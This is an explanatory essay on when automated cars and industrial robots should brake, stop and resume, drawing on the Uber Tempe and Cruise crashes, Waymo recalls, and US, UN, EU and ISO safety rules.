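Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (the "jerk" limit). In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

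The operator received no alert when the one-second period began. Uber expected her to recognise the hazard herself and intervene only if a collision was imminent, not if the software had merely misclassified something. She would have had about a second to tell the difference.

After that second, the software would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard just to reduce the force of the impact. If a stationary obstacle already requires more braking than the limits allow, it will require even more a second later, so automatic hard braking could then follow only if the obstacle moved or the software's assessment changed.

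In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 s before impact, with the woman still in the car's path. The alert sounded, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit her at 39 mph. The car had already lost a few miles per hour because it was slowing for a planned right turn. It is unclear whether the gradual slowdown that was meant to follow the delay had started.

#### What the second was worth

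Take a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² immediately, with no lag in the brakes. If it begins 1.2 s before the expected impact, it has 24 m left, and its speed on reaching the person is

√(20² − 2 × 7 × 24) = 8 m/s.

If it begins 0.2 s before, it has 4 m left, and the speed is

√(20² − 2 × 7 × 4) ≈ 18.5 m/s.

The car hits with 16% of its original kinetic energy in the first case and 86% in the second. Braking earlier also delays the car's arrival by half a second, during which someone walking at 1.4 m/s gets 0.7 m further across the road.

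If harm is roughly proportional to that energy, braking at 1.2 s prevents 84% of it and braking at 0.2 s prevents 14%. With *M* = 1000 and *F* = 20, hard braking is then justified if the chance that the person is real exceeds 2.3% at 1.2 s, or 12.5% at 0.2 s. A design that withholds hard braking because the collision has become unavoidable assigns almost no value to a slower impact.

The jerk limit was probably as harmful as the suppression. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s² of braking. If the car in the example had begun braking 1.2 s before impact under that limit, it would still have hit the person at about 15.8 m/s. Under the same limit, a car at 44 mph would have had to start braking about 2.1 s before impact to stop in time, compared with 1.4 s with instant full braking. In Tempe, suppression alone did not prevent a timely stop, because by 1.2 s before impact the car could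 no longer stop in time within Uber's limits.

Slowing down earlier could have changed that. Suppose the car in the example had begun braking at 2 m/s² when the label began to alternate, 3.8 s before impact. When the software registered the emergency, the car would have been travelling at 14.8 m/s with about 31 m left. Even with the old jerk limit, it could have stopped in about 25 m if nothing suppressed the braking. Whether changing labels justify slowing down depends on how often they occur with harmless objects, and the NTSB gives no figure for that.

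#### The operator and the disabled brakes

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down 6 s before impact and up about 1 s before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to avoid the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each car, one of them to annotate events, until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB does not determine legal liability, which was a matter for the prosecution and civil claims that followed.

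The Volvo had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on. The system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked at 1.4 s. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

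#### What Uber changed

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, after gradually shortening and then removing the suppression period. Its cars now braked in an emergency even if they could only soften the impact, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. At the higher limit, the car in the example would hit the person at about 10.6 m/s instead of 15.8 m/s. The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two people again.

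Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to Uber, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the original impact and began controlled braking more than 4 s before it. That result came more from better identification than from any change in the threshold.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining that suppression with a design that did not brake to soften an impact, which removed a layer of protection.

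### How often machines stop for nothing

Uber had some reason to fear false alarms, but there is little evidence on how much harm false stops cause. Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had caused no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. However, the company was reporting on its own cars, and it had changed much of the software at the same time. The cars also drove at no more than 25 mph, so the result does not show what would have happened at the speeds Uber drove in Tempe.

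Before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. This could be because the test cars braked unexpectedly, but it could equally be because the other drivers weren't paying attention. The NTSB does not give the causes.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 for false braking, according to *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* in Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. NHTSA had 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, though the agency reported no resulting crashes at that time. The investigation opened in May 2023 and was still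 active in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of the true rate, because drivers need not report a false stop and nobody knows how many miles the trucks had driven. Truck drivers who commented on proposed federal rules said that the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a curve had triggered false braking.

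For cars and other light vehicles, Standard No. 127 limits false braking directly. The test uses a steel trench plate, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, the kind road crews lay over holes. A car can drive over the plate, but radar could register it as an obstacle. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration that manual braking alone would produce. A car can therefore slow slightly for the plate and still pass, which fits the idea that false responses are tolerable if they are mild.

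Passing the test is limited evidence of how a vehicle will perform on the road. Under the eCFR text, the track must be dry, with no rain or fog, and the vehicle may not be driven towards a low sun or under bridges or overhead signs. These conditions make the test repeatable, but they exclude the overpass shadows that the truck drivers complained about. The test also gives only a yes or no for a known object, whereas the expected-cost rule requires the rate of false stops per mile and the harm each one does.

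No manufacturer has to meet the standard yet. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The agency estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. NHTSA partly revised the rule that November, and the head of the carmakers' association then said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

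On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. The proposal is open to comment, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as final. NHTSA points to preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks the public for data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected braking, so it still lacks good figures for *F*. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways".

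### Putting a price on lives

Many people will object in principle to the expected-cost rule. They would say that no amount of time saved can justify a pedestrian's death, even if a million passengers each arrive ten seconds earlier.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed danger is than a false stop. A car that stops when the probability of danger reaches *t* behaves as if a missed danger were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false stop. At a threshold of 1% the ratio is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. Only a threshold of zero would give a life unlimited weight, but a car with that threshold would never move, because the probability of danger is never zero. Uber's one-second suppression of braking also implied a ratio, whether or not anyone at the company had calculated it.

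False stops can injure people as well as delay them, so *F* includes both harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one false hard stop in 10,000 leads to a death and that carrying on into a real danger kills one time in five. If only deaths count, the threshold is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.2), or about 0.05%. Someone who gives delay no weight therefore still needs a threshold, though one lower than 2%, and with these figures a 1% alarm would justify hard braking after all.

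A threshold for stopping implies a ratio between the loss from stopping needlessly and the loss from failing to stop. It does not follow that the ratio is acceptable, or that anyone should choose the threshold by weighing the two losses. A regulator could begin with a limit on the risk that a car may impose on any one pedestrian and derive the threshold, and therefore the ratio, from that limit. The law of armed conflict starts instead from a presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

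The sum *F* + *M* also does not show who bears each loss. Passengers and the operating company gain from fewer false stops, but the pedestrian bears the risk without having agreed to it. There is therefore a good case for leaving delay out of *F*, or giving it very little weight, when the person in danger is outside the vehicle. The risk to people in the car behind must stay in *F*, because they have not agreed to it either.

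A car travelling at 10 m/s does less harm in a collision than a faster one, is less likely to cause a rear-end crash if it makes a false stop, and has more time to check what it has seen. But keeping to that speed delays every trip, including the great majority on which nothing would have gone wrong. Anyone who objects to giving delay any weight would have to keep cars at or below that speed wherever people might cross.

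## What a safe halt is on the road

To stop safely, a car has to brake in time, come to rest somewhere that doesn't create a new danger, and stay there until it has a good reason to move. The last two are harder after a wrong identification than after a flat tyre, because the software that made the mistake also chooses where to stop and when to leave.

### Emergency stops, manoeuvres and conditions

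An emergency stop is hard braking to avoid or soften an imminent collision. A minimal risk manoeuvre brings an automated vehicle to rest when it can't continue its trip safely. It should end in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition.

A car can come to a stable stop more or less by luck. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up in that state. They also avoid calling the result a "safe" condition, because the lowest risk available at that moment may still be unacceptably high.

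The UN already has binding rules for such stops in one kind of system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along its lane while a driver sits ready to take over. The 2022 amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation treats the stops differently:

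| | Begins when | Braking | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency manoeuvre | A collision is imminent | Over 5 m/s², up to full braking | The car may drive off again by itself |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The driver ignores a request to take over, or something fails severely | Aims at 4 m/s² or less | Standstill, unless the driver takes over |
| Standstill after that manoeuvre | The car has stopped | None | The car stays until a person makes it move |

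A collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid it, in the wording quoted by WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*.

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², compared with 28.6 m at 7 m/s². The gentler braking would therefore not stop the car before it reached a person standing 40 m ahead. From 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² stops the car in about 9 s and 163 m, which gives drivers behind time to react but works only if the lane ahead is clear.

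How the trip resumes, shown in the table's last column, matters just as much. Under Regulation No. 157, an emergency stop only suspends the trip, and the car can resume once the collision risk has gone. A minimal risk manoeuvre cancels automated driving, and a person must decide to restart it. Letting the car resume by itself is reasonable if the emergency was a vehicle that cut in and then drove away, but less so if the software misidentified the reason for the stop, since it may also be wrong about whether the danger has passed.

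### The UN regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted a regulation for automated driving systems, including those with no driver on board, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls it the first global regulation of fully autonomous driving.

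The text the forum adopted is still a draft regulation, numbered 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July. It becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force on the day it is adopted as a regulation, except in countries that had objected. A companion text, called a global technical regulation, is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars without prior approval from an authority.

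The new regulation calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". It specifies when a car must reach that state but not how or where, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises proposed guidance on the regulation. Under that guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. It could, for example, stop in its lane, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking spot.

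Regulation No. 157 sets a braking figure that can be checked on a test track. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the new text relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and on monitoring cars in use. This is reasonable because no single stopping place is right for both a tunnel and a suburban street. But authorities would then need reports of stops that went badly, and the draft did not require all of them. In April 2026 SAE proposed new wording for the rule on reporting a failure to reach the stopped state, and kept its four existing cases. SAE explained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the rule does not require a report of a stop in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define, or of a stop during which conflicts occur. A manufacturer might therefore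 not have to report a car that stopped across a fire station's exit.

### Whether a wrong identification triggers a stop

Regulation No. 157 does not require a car to stop because it has misidentified something. It lists an unresponsive driver and severe failures as reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, and imminent collision as the reason for an emergency manoeuvre. A misidentification can lead to an emergency manoeuvre, but only after the software has corrected it enough to detect an imminent collision, which in Tempe happened 1.2 s before impact.

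The technical standards have a similar gap. According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE's taxonomy names two events that call for a fallback: a system failure that affects performance and an exit from the car's operating conditions. The British standards body's definition, *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2023), lists breakdowns, system failure, departure from operating conditions and an unresponsive driver as examples of such events. The international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres does not cover how a car detects that it needs one, according to a summary of ISO (2024).

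*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists 27 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including flooding, roadworks with special signals, and unruly passengers, but not misclassification. "Internal software error" and the lack of reliable sensor information come closest, but neither describes software that runs as designed on good sensor data and still misclassifies something with high confidence.

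The draft regulation of 2026 probably addresses misidentification by regulating its consequences. Under the companion text, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must match that of a "competent and careful human driver", according to comments the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) sent to NHTSA. A car that hit a pedestrian it had labelled as a box could break both rules. The Alliance, which represents carmakers, objects that the first rule is impossible to meet in full and that nobody can yet measure compliance with the second. Even if both rules survive, neither specifies how much doubt about a label should make the car slow down.

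Another standard, ISO 21448, does cover harm from software that works as designed but isn't good enough, which includes most misclassifications. But it guides engineers while they develop and test the car, and a manufacturer could follow it carefully without giving the car a way to detect a particular error on the road.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove off with her underneath it. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash and published Exponent's technical report in January 2024. The account below follows that report.

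The pedestrian was crossing a junction against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but had almost no time to slow. It struck her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped.

The software had tracked her only intermittently after the first impact, and its estimate of her position was wrong when the car hit her. It detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7.7 mph.

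The car stopped the second time because its diagnostics detected what they treated as a wheel fault, not because it had recognised her. One rear wheel was spinning against her and so turning at a different speed from the others. A wide-angle side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

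The car's software misidentified both a person and an event. It got the woman's position wrong and then lost track of her, and it put the collision in the wrong category. A better pedestrian detector might have prevented both errors, but a rule that did not depend on the kind of collision might also have prevented the second.

The pull-over was a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise's engineers had a plausible reason to program it, because leaving the lane after a scrape with another car is usually sensible on a busy street. But the manoeuvre was low-risk only if the software had classified the collision correctly.

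If the car's speed rose and fell evenly, the movement lasted about 3.5 s. A remote operator would have had very little chance of seeing the problem and stopping the car in that time, so any useful check had to come before the car moved.

#### A rule for staying halted

Once the car is stationary, checking no longer uses up stopping distance, and the car can collect evidence for as long as waiting is cheap. The expected-cost rule can therefore be turned round. Let *q* be the probability that someone is under or against the car, *M* the loss from driving off in that case, and *W* the loss from waiting needlessly. The car should stay where it is if

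*q* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

With *M* = 1000 and *W* = 1 for a short wait on a city street, the threshold is about 0.1%. On a fast road, where waiting is more dangerous, *W* might be 50, and the threshold would be about 5%. These losses are invented, but no plausible figures would have justified moving in San Francisco. A person had been in front of the car, the car had hit something, and the software no longer had her position, so the probability that she was underneath was far above 5%.

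Regulation No. 157, which did not apply to Cruise's cars, requires a car to stop after any collision it can detect. The Cruise car did stop. That requirement does not specify how long a car must stay stopped. The draft of the 2026 companion text quoted by the Alliance goes further and requires "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. Under that rule, the car could not have pulled over without such direction, however it had classified the collision.

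The Alliance objects that the rule seems to assume such an agent will be nearby, although emergency services in parts of the United States take a long time to arrive. This is a fair objection to letting only the police release a car, but it doesn't follow that the car should release itself. A trained remote operator, or someone at the scene in contact with one, could release the car sooner.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change their software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one.

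### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Three of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned stops that failed at different points. One covered cars that could drive into closed freeway work zones. This was mainly a failure to recognise the closure, because a car that had identified it would have had no reason to drive in. The cars may have detected individual cones or signs without recognising that together they marked the road as closed.

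Another recall covered cars that slowed for floodwater but did not stop. The software had evidence of the hazard, so the failure was in not stopping. A car can reasonably slow for a shallow puddle, but if its sensors can't measure the water's depth, slowing down won't show whether it can get through. It should stop before the edge unless it has other evidence of the depth, such as from vehicles ahead.

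The third, reported on 30 November, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. It resembles the Cruise crash more than the other two do, because the car stopped and then moved again too soon. The cause may still have been a failure of recognition. A car stopped at a junction may move off when the light turns green, even though an officer in front of it has overruled the light.

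The draft UN rules would require a car to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* lists instructions such as orders to pull over, stop after a collision and move out of the way. The manufacturer may meet the requirement through remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car. The document's examples of how agents may give instructions are lights, sirens, audio messages and written or illuminated signs. The final guidance should add hand signals, which police officers often use.

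The number of recalled cars is a poor measure of how often a fault occurs, because a software recall usually covers every car that runs the affected version, including those that never encountered a closed freeway. Motor1 reported at least 13 work-zone incidents among 3,871 cars, or about one for every 300 cars. A rate per mile would measure the risk better, and a rate per closed work zone encountered would be better still.

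Each of the three failures needs a different remedy. A car that misses a closure needs better recognition, while one that recognises floodwater and keeps rolling needs a lower threshold for halting. A car that stops correctly for an officer and then leaves needs a stricter condition for resuming, such as a rule that a green light is not enough while a person stands in its path facing the car.

### When stopping is dangerous

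A stationary car can be a serious hazard. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane just past a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), first sees it from 100 m away. If that driver takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s², they will still hit the robotaxi at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). A few hundred metres further on, the same stop might be harmless.

How hard the car brakes matters too. In a simple example, two cars are travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, 15 m apart. The front car is automated and brakes at 7 m/s² for something that isn't there. The driver behind starts braking 1.5 s later, at 6 m/s², and hits the front car at 10 m/s. If the front car had braked at 4 m/s² instead, the car behind would have stopped about 2 m short of it.

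Brettin and colleagues refer to an earlier simulation, by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could be unsafe. The result depends particularly on how closely people follow, but it does mean that a straight stop can't be assumed to be safe.

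The case against stopping is even stronger on a rail crossing. A train cannot steer and may need several hundred metres to brake, so if a car's confidence in an identification drops while it is halfway across, it should usually clear the track before stopping. A better precaution is to keep the car from entering the crossing until it has room to leave on the other side.

A stopped car can also harm people its sensors cannot detect, such as a patient several streets away waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking. The loss from waiting, *W*, can therefore rise from almost nothing to a very large value while the car's view of the street hardly changes. A siren, a message from the fire service or a call to the operating company must be able to change the car's decision.

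None of this justifies moving the car after a collision with a person who might be underneath. An ambulance crew can be told why the car is there, or can use another lane, whereas driving off could immediately injure the person. An approaching train or a fire could be an exception, because staying might kill both the passengers and the person under the car.

#### Choosing where to stop

Recent papers propose alternatives to braking in place. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that what a car needs after a fault depends on the fault. A car that only has to stop needs working brakes and some steering, while one that has to continue slowly to an exit also needs enough perception to drive there. Engineers can decide which parts need a backup once they know which of these the car must be able to do.

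After a misidentification, the car still works mechanically, but its perception is in doubt. A long drive to a perfect parking place relies heavily on perception, which an immediate stop hardly needs. A car that has lost track of a nearby pedestrian should therefore make a shorter manoeuvre than a car with a failing battery, even if it stops somewhere less convenient.

Kröger and Brettin discuss earlier work that would let a car continue within tighter limits, for example at lower speed in freezing weather. They also cite a proposal to judge stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. The three can be multiplied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet's cars make one such stop every 10,000 km, that each minute in a live lane carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious crash, and that a stop lasts 20 minutes. That makes

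(1/10,000) × (1/100,000) × 20 = 2 × 10⁻⁸

serious crashes per kilometre, or two per 100 million km. Getting the car away in 5 minutes instead of 20 would reduce this by as much as making the stops four times rarer. A company can often send help faster more easily than it can eliminate errors from its software.

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a separate system built for that purpose. A car might reach a construction site that it cannot drive through by itself and ask a remote operator to guide it. If the connection then degrades, the operator can't control the car, and its own system is outside the conditions for which it was designed. The car could hit a worker or brake abruptly in front of a lorry. The requirement is demanding and would keep remotely guided cars out of some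 sites that they could usually get through, but safety would no longer depend on a mobile network that nobody can guarantee.

### Resuming a trip

Existing rules cover leaving a stop in much less detail than reaching one. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as Kröger and Brettin quote it, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after confirmation that its cause "is no longer present". The car's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both can provide this confirmation. The stricter ISO standard always requires a person to interact with the system before it resumes.

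National rules differ on how a stopped car gets moving again. In Germany, according to Kröger and Brettin, the car proposes manoeuvres for returning to traffic, and a remote supervisor checks and accepts one. The supervisor can also suggest an alternative, which the car carries out if its system accepts it. In Switzerland, if the car can't leave the stop by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault persists, or for one that could continue with reduced performance.

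After a misidentification, the car's own check that the cause of the stop has gone is weak protection, because the car may have the wrong cause. In the Cruise crash, the software had recorded a side impact. A check for whatever had touched the car's side could have found nothing and cleared the car to leave with the woman still underneath.

The car should therefore need new evidence before it moves again, gathered after it stopped and preferably from a source that did not contribute to the original error. If it stopped because the camera and the lidar disagreed about an object, it could wait until the object has moved away and both sensors show an empty lane. It would not be enough for the same classifier to stop detecting a pedestrian, who may have walked off but may also have fallen below the sensors' field of view.

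One practical test is whether the car can account for everyone it was tracking shortly before it stopped. If three people were within a few metres and the sensors can now find only two, the car should stay where it is until a person or system locates the third. This test would have applied in San Francisco whether or not the car classified the collision correctly. It would also cause some needless waits in crowds, where trackers often confuse one person with another, so a company might accept a less strict version after an ordinary stop without contact.

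After contact, the check has to include the space under the car. If the manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, the EU rules require cameras that show the operator the car's interior and surroundings, but these may not show what is under the floor. A camera under the body could, unless dirt or collision damage has blocked its view. Otherwise someone at the scene has to look. Letting the car creep forward and stop if it meets resistance is not an acceptable substitute, because the resistance might be a person, and the Cruise car's wheel-speed check stopped it only after 20 feet.

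Human confirmation is most useful when the person can see something the software has missed. An operator who receives only the message "side impact, pull over?" would probably approve, but one who also had the side-camera image from San Francisco might have noticed the woman's legs. The operator should have the raw images and the last known positions of people nearby, and the car should stay halted if the operator is unsure or the connection fails.

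Kröger and Brettin doubt how well people will do this job. A remote operator may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly from incomplete data, perhaps while responsible for several other cars. They expect operators to make errors, although fewer as they gain experience. They think better technology could eventually replace the operator in some cases, but that outside help is indispensable while autonomous cars are being introduced.

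Asking a person for confirmation after every halt would also be impractical. If each of 3,000 cars made one unexplained stop an hour and each confirmation took 30 s, the company would need 25 operators working without a pause. A car that braked for a plastic bag, touched nothing and now has a clear view of the bag on the verge can reasonably continue by itself. One that has hit something it cannot identify, or has lost track of a person close by, should wait for someone to look.

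## Stopping industrial robots near people

Factories have long protected people from robots by stopping the machine when anything enters the area around it. This works better in a factory than on a road because a robot arm is bolted to the floor, the employer decides who may go near it, and it can usually stop without endangering anyone. The rule also avoids most of the identification problem, because the robot stops regardless of what has entered.

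### Stopping for anything

The usual sensors are light curtains (rows of light beams across an opening), laser scanners that sweep an area of floor, and pressure-sensitive mats. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place such safeguards, defines their detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone (ISO, 2024). An engineer can check a light curtain by pushing a rod of the specified thickness through it. If the rod stops the robot, a wrist of the same thickness will too.

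This approach, called presence sensing, is unaffected by wrong labels but has other weaknesses. Someone who has walked through a light curtain no longer interrupts it, so ISO requires extra measures to prevent a restart wherever a whole person could be inside the guarded area. The standard's distances also assume that people walk or reach at ordinary speeds, without running, jumping or falling. They assume an age of at least 14, so they don't account for children like the seven-year-old boy at the Moscow chessboard.

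The rule reduces output. In an invented example, a robot packs ten boxes a minute and something enters its zone 40 times in an eight-hour shift. If each stop lasts 30 s, the robot loses 20 minutes and 200 boxes, about 4% of the shift's output. If 30 of those entries were driverless carts with nobody near them, software that recognised the carts would recover 150 boxes. Under the expected-cost rule, losing a few hundred boxes matters much less than crushing a worker. But frequent false stops may also tempt workers to disable the sensor that protects them.

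Loaded pallets also have to pass in and out, and they break a light curtain just as a person does. Factories deal with this by muting, which automatically suspends the curtain's stop signal while other sensors detect the pattern expected of a pallet. ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells, has a section on muting (ISO, 2025). Muting is a crude form of classification, and someone who walks in close behind a pallet might not trigger a stop. Traditional factories therefore still rely on identification, but only at one opening and for a few seconds at a time.

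### Three ways to stop

Machine designers distinguish three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors at once, and brakes bring the arm to rest | The arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, and then the power goes off | The controls must keep working until the arm is still |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and hold it still with the power on | A powered arm could start to move, so something has to monitor it |

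A category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors, is useful when the controls themselves may be faulty. After a misidentification, the motors and brakes still work, so a controlled stop is usually better. Cutting the power can also create a new danger, for example if an unpowered gripper drops a heavy part on the person beside it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and makes similar distinctions. After a normal stop, the power to the motors must go off. If production requires a stop with the power on, the machine must monitor and maintain that stop. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".

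Under the regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine but only permit a restart, so a person has to decide to start it again. In the terms used for cars, the button cancels the action. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may resume by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A protective stop, which a safety function triggers to protect people, can therefore suspend the work until the area is clear.

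### Speed and separation monitoring

Many jobs need a person close to a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep working as long as the person is far enough away for it to stop before contact. ISO published the method in 2016 in technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated it. The annex on separation distance is now normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

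Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the formula in the 2016 specification. With constant speeds, it reduces to

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

Here *S* is the smallest permissible distance, *v*ₕ the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the person. *T*ᵣ is the time the system takes to react, *T*ₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, and *B* the distance it covers while stopping. *C* allows for how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

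Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | given | 0.15 m |
| Margins *C* and *Z* | given | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

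More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, which a robot can reduce only by reacting and stopping sooner. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the same 0.4 s and could reach the arm before it stopped.

Suppose software needs another 0.2 s to decide whether the object is a person, and the robot keeps moving at full speed meanwhile. The person covers another 0.32 m and the robot another 0.20 m, so the required distance rises to 1.71 m. If the protected area is a circle around the robot's gripper, it grows from 4.4 m² to 9.2 m². To stay within the original 1.19 m, the robot would have to slow to about 0.48 m/s, assuming it brakes equally hard. A classifier therefore saves production time only if it avoids more delay than the larger area or lower speed causes.

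The robot can also slow down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. As a person moves from the outer boundary to the inner one, the robot's speed falls linearly from full speed to zero. If the boundaries are 1.2 m and 2.4 m from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 m away.

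### The death in South Korea

The South Korean worker in the bell-pepper case was a man in his forties employed by a robot company. On the evening of 7 November 2023, he was checking a robot's sensor at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong when the machine crushed him. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* and a Telegraph headline listed in the AI Incident Database stated as fact that the robot had taken him for a box. Dawn's *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, instead attributed this view to the police.

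Within two days, police officials gave a different account. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, said the robot was not an advanced, artificially intelligent one but a machine that simply moved boxes onto pallets, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). A second official, who was not authorised to speak to reporters, said security camera footage indicated the man had approached the robot carrying a box. The official thought the box had probably triggered the machine, and said the robot had clearly not confused a human with a box.

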